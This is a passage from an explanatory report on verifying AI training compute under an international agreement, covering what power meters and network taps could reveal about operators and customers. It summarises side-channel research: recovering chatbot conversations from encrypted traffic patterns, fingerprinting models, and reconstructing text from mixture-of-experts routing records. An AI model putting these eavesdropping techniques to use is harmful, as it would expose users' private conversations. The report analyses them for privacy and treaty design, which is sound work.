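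The researchers also projected what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering. For the same number of models, 17, the classifier would find a fifth of these conversations without any false alarms. But if just one unrelated conversation in 10,000 set off an alarm, there would be five false alarms for every correct one, and the test used fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions, too few to rule out that rate. The experiment also covered only one topic.

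OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft deployed fixes between August and October 2025, after McDonald and Bar Or had collected their main results. In the researchers' tests, random padding lowered the score for one model from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. Sending five tokens at a time and inserting fake messages each had a similar effect on a version of the same model. The researchers judged that padding probably removed the practical risk from the attacks then known.

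*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports less reassuring results. It examines seven common chatbot deployments, all with some form of padding or grouping, and classes only one as fully defended. The attacker uses the same medical or legal chatbot as the victim, collects example conversations and the traffic they produce, and has a language model write a conversation that fits the victim's traffic. On average, the attack recovered about 70 percent of the information in a conversation. The researchers compared characters, phrases and meaning, so the figure does not mean that 70 percent of the words were exactly right.

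Later work shows how much the rhythm of a reply can reveal. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) identified with 97.7 percent accuracy which of ten small open-weight models was answering. Even two versions of one model with different later training were easy to tell apart. The classifier had been trained on all ten models, so it was again choosing from a known list. When groups of AI agents worked together, encrypted traffic revealed which of ten kinds of task they were doing up to 90.7 percent of the time. The researchers concluded that a defence has to reshape the whole pattern of traffic, because disguising only message size or only timing leaves other clues.

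*Mirage* (2026) applies this approach to a narrower leak. Services store the results of recent prompts and answer repeated prompts faster, so an attacker can test whether someone else has just sent the same prompt. *Mirage* delays the entire reply by the time the stored result saved. Delaying only the first token would still expose the stored result, because the tokens computed in the meantime would then arrive in a burst.

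### Reconstructing text from expert selections

Mixture-of-experts models create another risk for customers, this time inside the data center. A router in the model chooses which experts process each token. These choices depend on the text, so a record of them may be enough to recover the text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Each of its 24 layers sends every token to 4 of 32 experts. They ran 100 million tokens of web text through the model, recorded the choices, and trained a second model to turn the choices back into text. On new passages of 32 tokens, it recovered 91.2 percent of the tokens exactly. A simpler model that decoded each token separately recovered 63.1 percent.

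The expert choices have more than enough capacity to identify each token. Choosing four of 32 experts allows 35,960 combinations per layer. The researchers estimate that the choices across all layers carry at most 206 bits per token, while identifying one of the model's 201,088 possible tokens takes at most 17.6 bits. The information in the choices overlaps heavily from layer to layer, but the extra capacity helps explain why random errors in the record made the reconstruction worse without preventing it.

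The attack needs a great deal of access. The attacker must know which experts each token went to in every layer, the order of the tokens, and how the model divides text into tokens. They also need many examples of text with the matching expert choices, from the same model or a closely related one. Nuriyev and Kulp did not systematically test longer passages, records from only some layers, or a different family of models. They also took the record of expert choices as given rather than extracting it from a physical signal, although they cite earlier work that inferred such choices from a GPU's performance counters.

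A tap that measures only volume would rarely provide such a record, because servers process many tokens together. If 4,000 tokens pass through a layer at once and 900 of them go to a particular server, the tap shows that count but not which tokens they were. Several experts may also share a server, so the count may not show which expert received the tokens. The risk is greater when an operator handles very few requests at a time and gives each expert its own chip, or when the traffic is unencrypted and the tap records its content.

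A verifier could produce the examples it needs of traffic from known text. Anyone can run an open-weight model and generate as many as they like. For a closed model, the verifier could open an ordinary customer account, send known text, and record the resulting traffic, though it would still have to separate its own requests from everyone else's.

### Protecting operators and customers separately

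Taps inside a training cluster are the greatest risk for a state that wants to protect its companies' lead, because they could reveal a model's layout, its number formats and changes in the training method. Customers' conversations normally pass through the external link and the clusters that serve finished models, not through the cables inside a cluster that is training a model. An agreement can therefore set different rules for monitoring each place.

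Recording only the total traffic on the external link would protect customers' privacy well. Pouryousef and colleagues' classifier identified the right model 23 percent of the time when given only the total volume of each reply, compared with 87 percent when given the sizes of the separate bursts and 10 percent by chance. An hourly total for all customers would reveal far less about any one conversation, but could still show whether enough data was crossing the link for two sites to be training one model together.

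Totals are enough to check only some rules, though. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* argues that aggregate figures, such as total training compute or the share of computing spent on inference, cannot show whether an operator is using an approved model for a forbidden purpose. It therefore proposes capturing evidence of every pass through a model, preferably including the input and output text. The verifier would not receive this text directly, but to capture it the taps would have to record customers' conversations in full, which a limit on the size of training runs would not require.

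## Estimating training compute, size and schedule from facility records

A verifier may need little more than a site's electricity record to check a limit on the size of training runs. The record shows when the site was busy and how much energy it used, so a rival could use it to work out the dates of a training run and roughly how much compute went into it. With network tap readings as well, the rival could estimate the model's size and how much text the operator trained it on.

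A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 accelerators trains one model for 30 days, at one training step per second. Each accelerator, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts at the site's input and performs 4 × 10^14 useful floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. The site therefore draws 14 megawatts and uses about 10,000 megawatt-hours over the month, and the run performs 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. An observer reading the site meter learns the energy use and the dates, but has to estimate the rest.

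### Dates, stoppages and phases

Suppose the site draws 14 megawatts during training and 4 megawatts when its chips are idle, and the meter records hourly averages. An observer can tell to within an hour when the run began and ended, and can easily see a stoppage of several hours. But a ten-minute stoppage lowers that hour's average only to 12.3 megawatts, the same as if a sixth of the chips were idle for the full hour, so the observer can't distinguish the two from that reading. In daily averages, the same stoppage lowers the reading by half a percent, and a change in the weather could hide that drop by altering the cooling load.

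Real runs are less tidy. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers trained Apertus, an open Swiss language model with 70 billion parameters, on a public supercomputer. The main run lasted about three months and used up to 4,096 chips. Early on, slow storage and a fault in the chips' driver software caused frequent restarts and uneven speed. Once the engineers fixed these problems, training was steady apart from small, predictable dips. The paper charts training speed rather than power, but a power record would probably have shown the restarts, and so roughly when the run became steady.

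Some interruptions were planned. The supercomputer's scheduler gives each job a time limit, so the training program saved its state shortly before the limit and continued in a new job. An observer could mistake these restarts for breakdowns.

Checkpoints can also show up in a site's power records. According to *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026), saving a large model can pause calculation on many chips at once, so the site's power drops briefly and deeply, then climbs steeply. Apertus saved a checkpoint every 250 steps and did so in the background, which slowed training only slightly. Each step covered 16.8 million tokens, and at full scale each of the 4,096 chips processed 723 tokens per second, so a step took 5.7 seconds and the checkpoints came about 24 minutes apart.

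A meter that averages over each minute cannot show individual 5.7-second steps. But if its readings dipped every 24 minutes, an observer could guess that the operator saved a checkpoint after a round number of steps. Intervals of 200, 250 and 500 steps would imply steps of 7.1, 5.7 and 2.8 seconds. The observer could not tell which was right, but would have narrowed down the step time, which the averaging was supposed to hide.

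Changes in the number of chips are easier to see. The supercomputing centre temporarily gave the Apertus project more chips to help it meet release deadlines. At the 560 watts per chip that the project assumes, going from 2,048 to 4,096 chips would add 1.1 megawatts. A rival that noticed such a jump might suspect a deadline was near. If the load then became irregular after months of steady training, the operator might have moved on to reinforcement learning, which has to run several copies of the model side by side.

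These inferences are much weaker at a shared site. The supercomputer has 10,752 chips of the type that trained Apertus. The run used at most 38 percent of them, while other projects started and stopped on the rest.

A data center's operator may also have to share part of its schedule for reasons unrelated to the treaty. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation* proposes that data centers send the grid operator their planned power draw and the time windows in which checkpoints may fall, to help it plan for sudden power swings. Anyone who already had this information would learn less from a treaty meter.

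### From energy to operations

To turn energy into training compute, the observer first removes the energy that did not reach the chips, then estimates how much useful arithmetic the chips did with the rest:

C = E × s / (c × p) × F × u

Here E is the energy measured at the site meter, c is the ratio of the site's total energy to the energy its computing equipment uses, s is the chips' share of the equipment's energy, and p is the power of one chip. These four quantities give the total running time summed over all the chips. F is a chip's peak rate of calculation, and u is its utilisation, the fraction of that peak it achieves in useful work. The table uses plausible values for the hypothetical cluster.

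| Step | Assumed value | Result | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the site meter | | 10,080 MWh | Other jobs on the site |
| Remove cooling and electrical losses | c = 1.25 | 8,064 MWh | Climate and cooling design |
| Keep only the chips' share | s = 62.5% | 5,040 MWh | Ordinary processors, memory, fans and network |
| Divide by the power of one chip | p = 700 watts | 7.2 million chip-hours | Type of chip and its power setting |
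| Multiply by the peak rate | F = 10^15 FLOP per second | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Type of chip and number format |
| Multiply by utilisation | u = 40% | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | Quality of the operator's software |

Suppose the observer knows the type of chip and the number format, but knows only that c is between 1.1 and 1.4, s between 55 and 70 percent, and u between 30 and 50 percent. If all three errors pushed the estimate in the same direction, it could be as low as 0.6 × 10^25 or as high as 1.65 × 10^25. That range is narrow enough to distinguish this run from one ten times larger, but too wide to show whether it crossed a limit of 10^25.

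Published measurements can narrow some of these ranges. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) used power readings from servers with eight H100 GPUs to model their average draw during training. Its time-series data from Brookhaven National Laboratory cover a single server, so they leave out the effects of communication between servers. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) recorded H100 power every tenth of a second and scaled the readings up to simulate a whole facility. An observer has to do the reverse and infer the jobs from the site's total, which many combinations of jobs could produce.

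An operator's declaration of how many chips it has, and of what type, helps more because the observer can then count chip-hours, as in compute accounting, and skip the cooling calculation. The main remaining uncertainty is utilisation. Baker and colleagues put it anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent across all AI work, but note that training commonly reaches about 50 percent. An observer who knows that a site is training models, not serving customers, can therefore make a much better estimate.

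The number format is harder to guess from outside. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy an A100 GPU uses per operation. Operations on 32-bit numbers used 13.5 times as much energy as operations on 8-bit numbers. The most demanding values took nearly twice as much energy as zeros. A language-model layer processing real text used 2.5 picojoules per operation in one shape and 3.2 in another, so the model's design also affects how energy converts to operations. They conclude that power draw alone only weakly constrains the amount of computation. However, they expect frontier training to use 16-bit numbers, and their highest 16-bit measurement was only twice their lowest.

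The conversion depends on the power setting, even on the same chip with the same format. Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, ran 131 training jobs on H200 GPUs under different power caps. Speed generally fell proportionally less than power, because a cap slowed the arithmetic units but barely affected the memory. By their median figures, cutting power by 30 percent would slow a job on a dense model by about 24 percent, but the fine-tuning of a mixture-of-experts model by only about 14 percent. The dense job would then do 9 percent more work per joule, and the mixture-of-experts job 22 percent more.

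The meter also measures the energy used for calculations that chips repeat to save memory. Repeating the whole forward pass adds a third to the arithmetic in a training step.

### A rough check against a real run

Apertus allows a check because its developers published its training compute. *Apertus* (2025) reports 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and estimates that training used 5 gigawatt-hours, assuming 4,096 chips ran at 560 watts each for 90 days. The hypothetical cluster performs 5.7 × 10^11 FLOP per joule delivered to its chips. At that rate, 5 gigawatt-hours would yield 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, about 50% more than the published total.

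The error comes largely from counting time when the chips made no progress. Ninety days on 4,096 chips is 8.8 million chip-hours, but the main run used only about 6 million, excluding start-up time, failures and downtime. With 6 million chip-hours, the same method gives 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is within 3 percent of the published figure, though such a close match is partly luck. The 560 watts is also assumed rather than metered, so this is a better test of the arithmetic than of what a meter could achieve.

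An observer could make a larger mistake by attributing all of a project's energy to one training run. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists about 2 million chip-hours for the extra training that turned the first model into its successor. The whole project received 9 million chip-hours, which also had to cover post-training, evaluation and ablations (trial runs that test the effect of a single change). Attributing all 9 million to the extra training would overstate its compute more than fourfold.

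### Estimators tested on small machines

In 2026 a researcher tested whether a program could learn the conversion from examples. The first machine, a small Nvidia computer called the Jetson Orin Nano, ran 21 imitation training jobs that each kept the GPU at least 80 percent busy. The researcher used 14 jobs to calibrate the program, had it predict the operation counts of the other seven, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The true counts came from software that recorded the size of every calculation. The average error was 4.5 percent, although in 59 percent of the splits at least one job was off by more than 10 percent.

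The next machine had two V100s, an older data center GPU, joined by a fast link. The researcher tested 88 configurations, varying the model's width and depth, the batch size and the length of the text, and recorded power, memory activity and the traffic between the GPUs. A simple formula that used all three signals had a median error of 15.1 percent, slightly worse than the 12.9 percent it had with power alone. A small neural network that used all three signals and the length of the job had a median error of 10.4 percent. When the researcher chose settings to mislead the estimators, the median error rose to about 25 percent.

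These results suggest that power readings provide most of the information needed, but the experiments held the most troublesome factors constant. Each machine used a single number format, 32-bit on the Jetson and 16-bit on the V100s, and the researcher calibrated and tested each estimator on the same machine. The readings came from sensors built into the boards, so they excluded cooling, and an operator could falsify them. A verifier with only a site meter would have to estimate everything these sensors left out. Longer monitoring might not help much, because an error caused by the model's shape would persist as long as the shape stayed the same.

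### Why energy gives only a product

Training compute depends on both the size of the model and the amount of text. For most language models, a good approximation is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in training. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass needs about twice as much arithmetic, because it computes corrections both for the parameters and for the data flowing between layers. That makes six operations in all. For Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 7 percent below the published figure. The formula leaves out some of the arithmetic, including the comparisons between tokens in attention.

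Energy use gives an estimate of C, and therefore only of N multiplied by D. Training a large model on little text can use as much energy as training a small model on a lot. Step cadence does not distinguish the two, because at one step per second the hypothetical cluster performs 4 × 10^18 FLOP per step, which fits any row of this table.

| Parameters used per token | Tokens per step | Tokens in 30 days |
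|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 22 million | 58 trillion |
| 50 billion | 13 million | 35 trillion |
| 100 billion | 6.7 million | 17 trillion |
| 300 billion | 2.2 million | 5.8 trillion |

The observer needs a faster meter to measure the cadence, unless checkpoints reveal it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated how to detect training from a site's power, and found that the meter had to take at least two readings per second and average over no more than half a second. They also note that the cadence varies with model size, batch size, how work is divided among chips, the network and the hardware. An observer therefore can't infer the model's size from the cadence alone.

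Knowledge of common practice narrows the choice somewhat. According to one widely used rule, developers get the best model for a fixed amount of compute by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. An operator that followed this rule would have trained a model with 290 billion parameters on 5.9 trillion tokens. But developers often train smaller models for longer to make them cheaper to run. Apertus was trained on 214 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio the same energy implies 90 billion parameters and 19 trillion tokens. Knowing a rival's ratio is also useful because it shows how the rival balances the cost of training against the cost of serving customers.

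### Adding network traffic

A network tap can supply the missing parameter count, because the traffic in which replicas combine their gradients grows with it. If the traffic points to a dense model with 100 billion parameters, the energy implies 6.7 million tokens per step and 17 trillion tokens in total. Apertus shows how this might work on a real run. At 560 watts each, its 4,096 chips would use 13 megajoules in a 5.7-second step. Using the hypothetical cluster's 5.7 × 10^11 FLOP per joule and the known 70 billion parameters, an observer would estimate 17.7 million tokens per step, compared with the true figure of 16.8 million.

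Errors in either measurement carry over to the token estimate. If the observer could only narrow the hypothetical run's compute to between 0.6 × 10^25 and 1.65 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimate for a 100-billion-parameter model would range from 10 to 27 trillion tokens. The energy record also does little to show which gradient format was used, because 50, 100 and 200 billion parameters all imply plausible amounts of text.

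For a mixture-of-experts model, the number of training tokens remains uncertain even when the traffic gives an exact parameter count. Gradients and checkpoints cover all the parameters, but the N in 6ND counts only those that process a given token. Among the open-weight models that Colangelo and colleagues tested, Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, and gpt-oss-20b uses about 3.6 billion of its 21 billion. If traffic showed 300 billion parameters in the hypothetical run, a dense model would have trained on 5.8 trillion tokens, a model that used a sixth of its parameters per token on 35 trillion, and one that used a tenth on 58 trillion.

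The volume of traffic between experts would not directly reveal the active share, because it grows with both the number of tokens and the number of experts each token is routed to.

The amount of text the cluster reads from storage could, in principle, reveal how many tokens the run used and therefore the model's size. The prepared text for Apertus took up 63 terabytes, or about four bytes for each of its 15 trillion tokens. If a tap on the hypothetical cluster's storage links counted 140 terabytes of text, the run used about 35 trillion tokens and the model has about 50 billion active parameters. In practice, several chips may read the same passage, or the operator may copy the text to local disks before training starts. The text would also be hard to distinguish from checkpoints, because each step reads only about 53 megabytes of text, while checkpoints are several terabytes.

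## Inferring a rival's algorithmic efficiency

A competitor can usually buy access to a finished model and test it. If the competitor also knows how much compute went into the model, it can judge whether it could have done as well with the same amount. If it could not, the operator probably has better methods.

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures an improvement by the compute it saves, so a technique that reaches the same capability with a third of the operations triples efficiency. Improvements include better training data as well as better algorithms.

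Hardware efficiency is the number of operations a machine performs per joule or per dollar. An Nvidia H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so an operator that switches to 8-bit numbers can finish a run sooner and use less energy. The run still takes the same number of operations, so its algorithmic efficiency hasn't changed. Total spending is an even less reliable guide to algorithmic efficiency than energy use, because it also covers experiments and abandoned runs and depends on what the operator paid for its chips.

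Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to productivity, which economists calculate as the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital. In AI, the leftover is the capability that compute doesn't explain, so an error in measuring either compute or capability looks like a difference in algorithmic efficiency.

### From a meter reading to a ratio

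The inference rests on four premises:

1. The meter gives the compute of a training run.
2. The observer can match the run to a released model.
3. The observer can measure that model's capability.
4. The observer knows how much compute its own methods would need for the same capability.

The operator's apparent advantage A is then

A = C_own / C_run

where C_run is the compute of the operator's run and C_own is what the observer would have needed. If the run took 1 × 10^26 FLOP and the observer would need 4 × 10^26, the operator is four times as efficient.

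An error of 25 percent either way in the metered compute gives a range of 3.2 to 5.3. If the observer's figure for its own methods could also be wrong by a factor of two, the range widens to between 1.6 and 10.7. Reaching either end requires both errors to be at their limits and to compound, which rarely happens when errors are independent. Combining them as independent errors on a logarithmic scale gives about 1.9 to 8.4.

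Even with a perfect meter, the estimate would range from 2 to 8. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the observer's limited knowledge of its own methods, so a somewhat less accurate meter would barely protect the operator. The meter's error would have to approach a factor of two to contribute as much uncertainty.

### What the metered run leaves out

Developers train a leading model in stages, starting with pretraining on a large body of text. Later stages usually include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes. During reinforcement learning, the chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which leaves much of their arithmetic capacity unused. For their cost estimates, Denain and Wu assumed that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their peak rate in pretraining, but no more than 20 percent in reinforcement learning.

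Suppose half of a run's chip-hours went to pretraining at 40 percent of the chips' peak speed and half to reinforcement learning at 10 percent. An observer who assumed 40 percent throughout would estimate 1.6 times the actual number of operations, and a true fourfold advantage in algorithmic efficiency would look like a 2.5-fold one.

Distillation causes a larger error in the other direction. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the capabilities of BERT, the model it learned from, with 3 percent of the training compute. Someone metering only DistilBERT's run would have inferred a more than thirtyfold efficiency advantage, although most of the compute went into training BERT. For broad capabilities, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) weakly favours a several-fold reduction in compute, which is enough to explain a ratio of 4. Synthetic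 data, meaning training text that another model wrote, has the same effect if that model ran at a different site.

Distillation is a less convincing explanation for a model that outperforms everything on the market, because developers mainly use it to catch up with an existing model. If such a model were distilled, its teacher would probably be a stronger model that the operator had not released. The observer could look for the teacher's training run in earlier readings if treaty meters covered all of the operator's large sites.

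Matching a run to a model is also uncertain. Denain and Wu paired each period of spending with the models released one quarter later, and an observer with a site's training dates could do something similar. The method fails if the operator never releases the model, or if the run was a large experiment that didn't work.

Inferring efficiency can fail even for a released model. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it focused on the later training stages of a smaller model. An observer who expected each generation to be larger might have overestimated GPT-5's training compute and so underestimated OpenAI's efficiency.

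### How test scores distort the ratio

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks, and models can rank differently from one benchmark to another. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. But on software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Even with exact compute figures for both models, an observer might judge either developer more efficient, depending on which score they used.

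Small differences in score can also correspond to large differences in compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They used a test of general knowledge and reasoning called MMLU-Pro and found that ten times as much training compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. The log-odds of a score y are ln(y / (1 − y)). A rise from y₁ to y₂ is therefore worth a multiple of compute equal to

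M = 10^((log-odds of y₂ − log-odds of y₁) / 0.79)

An increase in test score from 80 to 85 percent corresponds to 2.8 times the compute. For the larger models from major developers, the slope was only 0.47, so the same increase corresponded to 5.6 times the compute. If an operator gained those five points by tuning its model to the test, the observer could mistake the tuning for a very large advantage in training.

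Models also score higher when they have more time to think before they answer. This extra computation happens when someone uses the model, so it does not appear in the training run. One estimate is that the gain from the first reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times the pretraining compute, although each answer takes much more compute to produce. Mertens and colleagues left such models out of their data for this reason. An observer can reduce the problem by giving both models the same thinking budget, and can deal with some of the tuning by writing new, private tests.

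### Comparing with the observer's own methods

The ratio also depends on who calculates it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain f(C) of a new training method over an old one. If the old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance, the new one needs C / f(C). Earlier studies usually treated f as a constant, but Gundlach and colleagues found that for some methods it grows with the size of the run.

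They trained small transformers alongside LSTMs, an older kind of language model. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Most of the other improvements they tested less than doubled efficiency and helped about equally at every scale. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that efficiency had increased 3,360-fold since the LSTM, mostly because of the transformer and a better balance between model size and amount of training text.

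The extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI considers heroic. A treaty observer faces a smaller version of the same problem. If its largest run took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, it has to extrapolate tenfold to estimate how much compute its own methods would need to match the operator's model. Any technique that works better at large scale could change the trend within that range.

Two observers could also draw different conclusions from the same reading. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models gains about 63 percent a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs, but nothing when measured against ordinary transformers, because the models stay twice as efficient as transformers throughout. A company that used LSTMs as its baseline would therefore see rapid gains where a company that used transformers would see none.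 An international inspectorate that trains no models would have no curve of its own, and would have to borrow one from a company or from published work on open models.

A model's efficiency also depends partly on luck. After allowing for compute, release date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. If these differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their standard deviation is a factor of about 4.3, and roughly one model in six would beat its own developer's average by a factor of four or more. Part of the spread probably comes from errors in public compute figures, which a meter would remove, but part of it reflects specialisation as well as trial and error. A ratio of 4 for one model is therefore weak evidence that the operator has better methods in general.

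### How a competitor could use a rough ratio

Even if the observer accepts all these doubts, a ratio somewhere between 1.6 and 10.7 would suggest that a better method exists and roughly how much money is worth spending to find it.

A run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP would cost the observer about $560 million, at $2 per chip-hour and the earlier hypothetical cluster's 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip. The operator's run would cost $140 million at the same prices, so the method would save the observer about $420 million per run. The saving is about $100 million at the pessimistic end of the range and about $1 billion at the optimistic end. Even $100 million would justify a research programme costing tens of millions if it had a fair chance of success, and the observer would save again on every later run.

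There is some precedent for developers acting on so little information. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1, in some cases with several times less training compute, which Epoch AI cites as a possible "four minute mile" effect. But competitors learned of that breakthrough from the product itself. A meter would help them only when a strong model could have come from either a better method or a bigger run, because they could use its readings to decide whether to look for the method or buy more chips.

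Such a hint might be especially useful for methods that work well only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that these methods may look unremarkable in small experiments, so a developer could discard them too early. Evidence that a competitor had achieved something similar in a full-sized run would be a reason to keep working on them.

But the ratio doesn't identify the method, or even whether it involves model design or training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an analysis published in September 2026, compared improvements in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo-2, an open model, with improvements in training text over a similar period. On a simple reading of its small-scale experiments, most of the progress came from better data. An observer who found one of the operator's techniques might also gain less efficiency than they hoped. When Gundlach and colleagues combined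 the improvements they tested, the total gain was 7.9 times, well below the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

The lead in months depends on how fast the field is improving. The eight-month halving time mentioned earlier is close to the 8.4 months in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), whose 95 percent interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3. At that pace, a factor of four is about 17 months of progress. More recent estimates put progress faster. Epoch AI's essay on software progress gives a guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold, which would make the lead seven months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a range of 16 to 60 times a year for developers catching up with an earlier model, which would make it four to six months. At these faster rates, a hint from the meter would soon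 lose its value.

### What a meter would add to public estimates

Outsiders already estimate the compute used in many training runs. Epoch AI's public database covers more than 3,700 models. The calculation is simple if a developer has published the model's size and the amount of training text, or the number of chips and the training time. Otherwise, analysts rely on leaks, comparable models and guesses about the hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a 90 percent interval for each confidence level: within a factor of 3 for "confident" figures, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones, which include the GPT-4 figure.

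The table applies these intervals to the 1 × 10^26 FLOP run. It also includes the range from the earlier energy calculation, for an observer who knew the chip type but had only the site's electricity record.

| Source of the compute figure | Run's compute, × 10^26 FLOP | Apparent advantage, own figure exact | Apparent advantage, own figure within a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter with 25% error | 0.75 to 1.25 | 3.2 to 5.3 | 1.6 to 10.7 |
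| Site's energy use | 0.6 to 1.65 | 2.4 to 6.7 | 1.2 to 13 |
| Public estimate, "confident" | 0.33 to 3 | 1.3 to 12 | 0.7 to 24 |
| Public estimate, "likely" | 0.1 to 10 | 0.4 to 40 | 0.2 to 80 |
| Public estimate, "speculative" | 0.03 to 31 | 0.1 to 124 | 0.06 to 248 |

A value below 1 would mean that the operator's methods are worse than the observer's. Only the two metered rows rule this out once the observer accounts for uncertainty in its own curve.

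Some public estimates of compute cannot be used to infer efficiency. When little else is available, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores, based on what a typical developer would have needed to reach them. Dividing capability by such an estimate would only recover the efficiency that the analysts had assumed. Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude these estimates from studies of benchmarks and compute. A meter reading would provide evidence of compute that does not depend on benchmark scores.

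Satellite images and building permits also provide independent evidence, but of a site's capacity rather than its use. Analysts count cooling units and backup generators to estimate how much power the site's computers can draw. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Outsiders often don't know which company uses a site, or how much of the site it uses.

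Suppose an outsider knows a site's capacity to within a factor of 1.4, but knows only that a training run used between a quarter and all of the chips and lasted six to eighteen weeks. The highest estimate of the run's compute is then more than twenty times the lowest. A treaty meter would supply the run's dates and most of the missing information about what share of the chips it used. It would provide even more new information in countries that don't publish building permits.

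Outsiders disagreed about why Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored unusually well for its release date, the kind of question a meter could settle. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered several explanations, including an unusually large increase in training compute and Anthropic's own AI speeding up its research. The price suggested a model about five times larger than its predecessor. *Over eight months of progress in two* guessed from Anthropic's overall supply of compute that training took 10^27 FLOP, but found no reliable figures for recent models. A reading of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have suggested that the score came from better methods, while 3 × 10^27 would have suggested that it came from scale.

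Repeated readings would reveal more than any single one. Suppose a site spends 2 × 10^26 FLOP on a model in January and 5 × 10^25 on an equally capable one in September. The operator has become four times as efficient, and the observer can calculate this without reference to its own methods. If the meter reads 20 percent too high both times, the error cancels in the ratio. The observer would still have to rule out distillation from the January model, which is a common way to make a version that needs less compute.

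Averaging readings from several models also reduces the effect of luck. With four independent models from one operator, the standard deviation shrinks from a factor of 4.3 to about 2.1, and the chance that luck alone would produce a fourfold average advantage falls from one in six to about 3 percent. An agreement that required reports on the compute of every large run for years would therefore give competitors much better evidence about an operator's methods than a single inspection would.

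## What household smart meters taught about privacy

Nobody outside the industry has years of meter readings from AI data centers, but researchers have studied what a home's electricity use reveals since the early 1980s. The work became urgent when electricity companies began installing smart meters, which record consumption at short intervals and send the readings to the supplier. Households were the main worry, but *Privacy-Aware Smart Metering* (2018), a survey of the research, notes that the readings could also reveal sensitive information about factories and data centers to their competitors.

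### Finding the appliances in the total

Load disaggregation means working out what each device used from a single measurement of the total. The engineer George Hart, in *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Monitoring*, an article from 1992, described how to do this from outside the house. An appliance that switches on raises the total by a characteristic amount, and lowers it by the same amount when it switches off. Suppose a meter records these changes one morning:

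| Time | Total before and after | Step | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | 300 to 550 watts | +250 | Refrigerator starts |
| 7:05 | 550 to 2,550 watts | +2,000 | Kettle starts |
| 7:08 | 2,550 to 550 watts | −2,000 | Kettle stops |
| 7:20 | 550 to 300 watts | −250 | Refrigerator stops |

Pairing the steps gives the energy each appliance used, about 83 watt-hours for the refrigerator and 100 for the kettle. A 250-watt lamp would produce the same step as the refrigerator, so Hart's device also measured reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and a motor without doing any work. The refrigerator's motor draws a lot of reactive power, and the lamp draws almost none. Washing machines are harder to track because they switch between several power levels, and dimmers are harder still because they produce no clear steps.

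Hart had already tested a prototype in three homes, where it detected 75 to 90 percent of the times that the appliances it had identified switched on or off. In *Residential Energy Monitoring and Computerized Surveillance via Utility Power Flows* (1989), he warned that the method could be used to spy on people. He had guessed from one home's readings that somebody took a shower at noon, and the residents confirmed it. In another home, he could tell when someone had made the heated water bed, because its heater ran for shorter periods under the blankets.

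### Daily routines and television programmes

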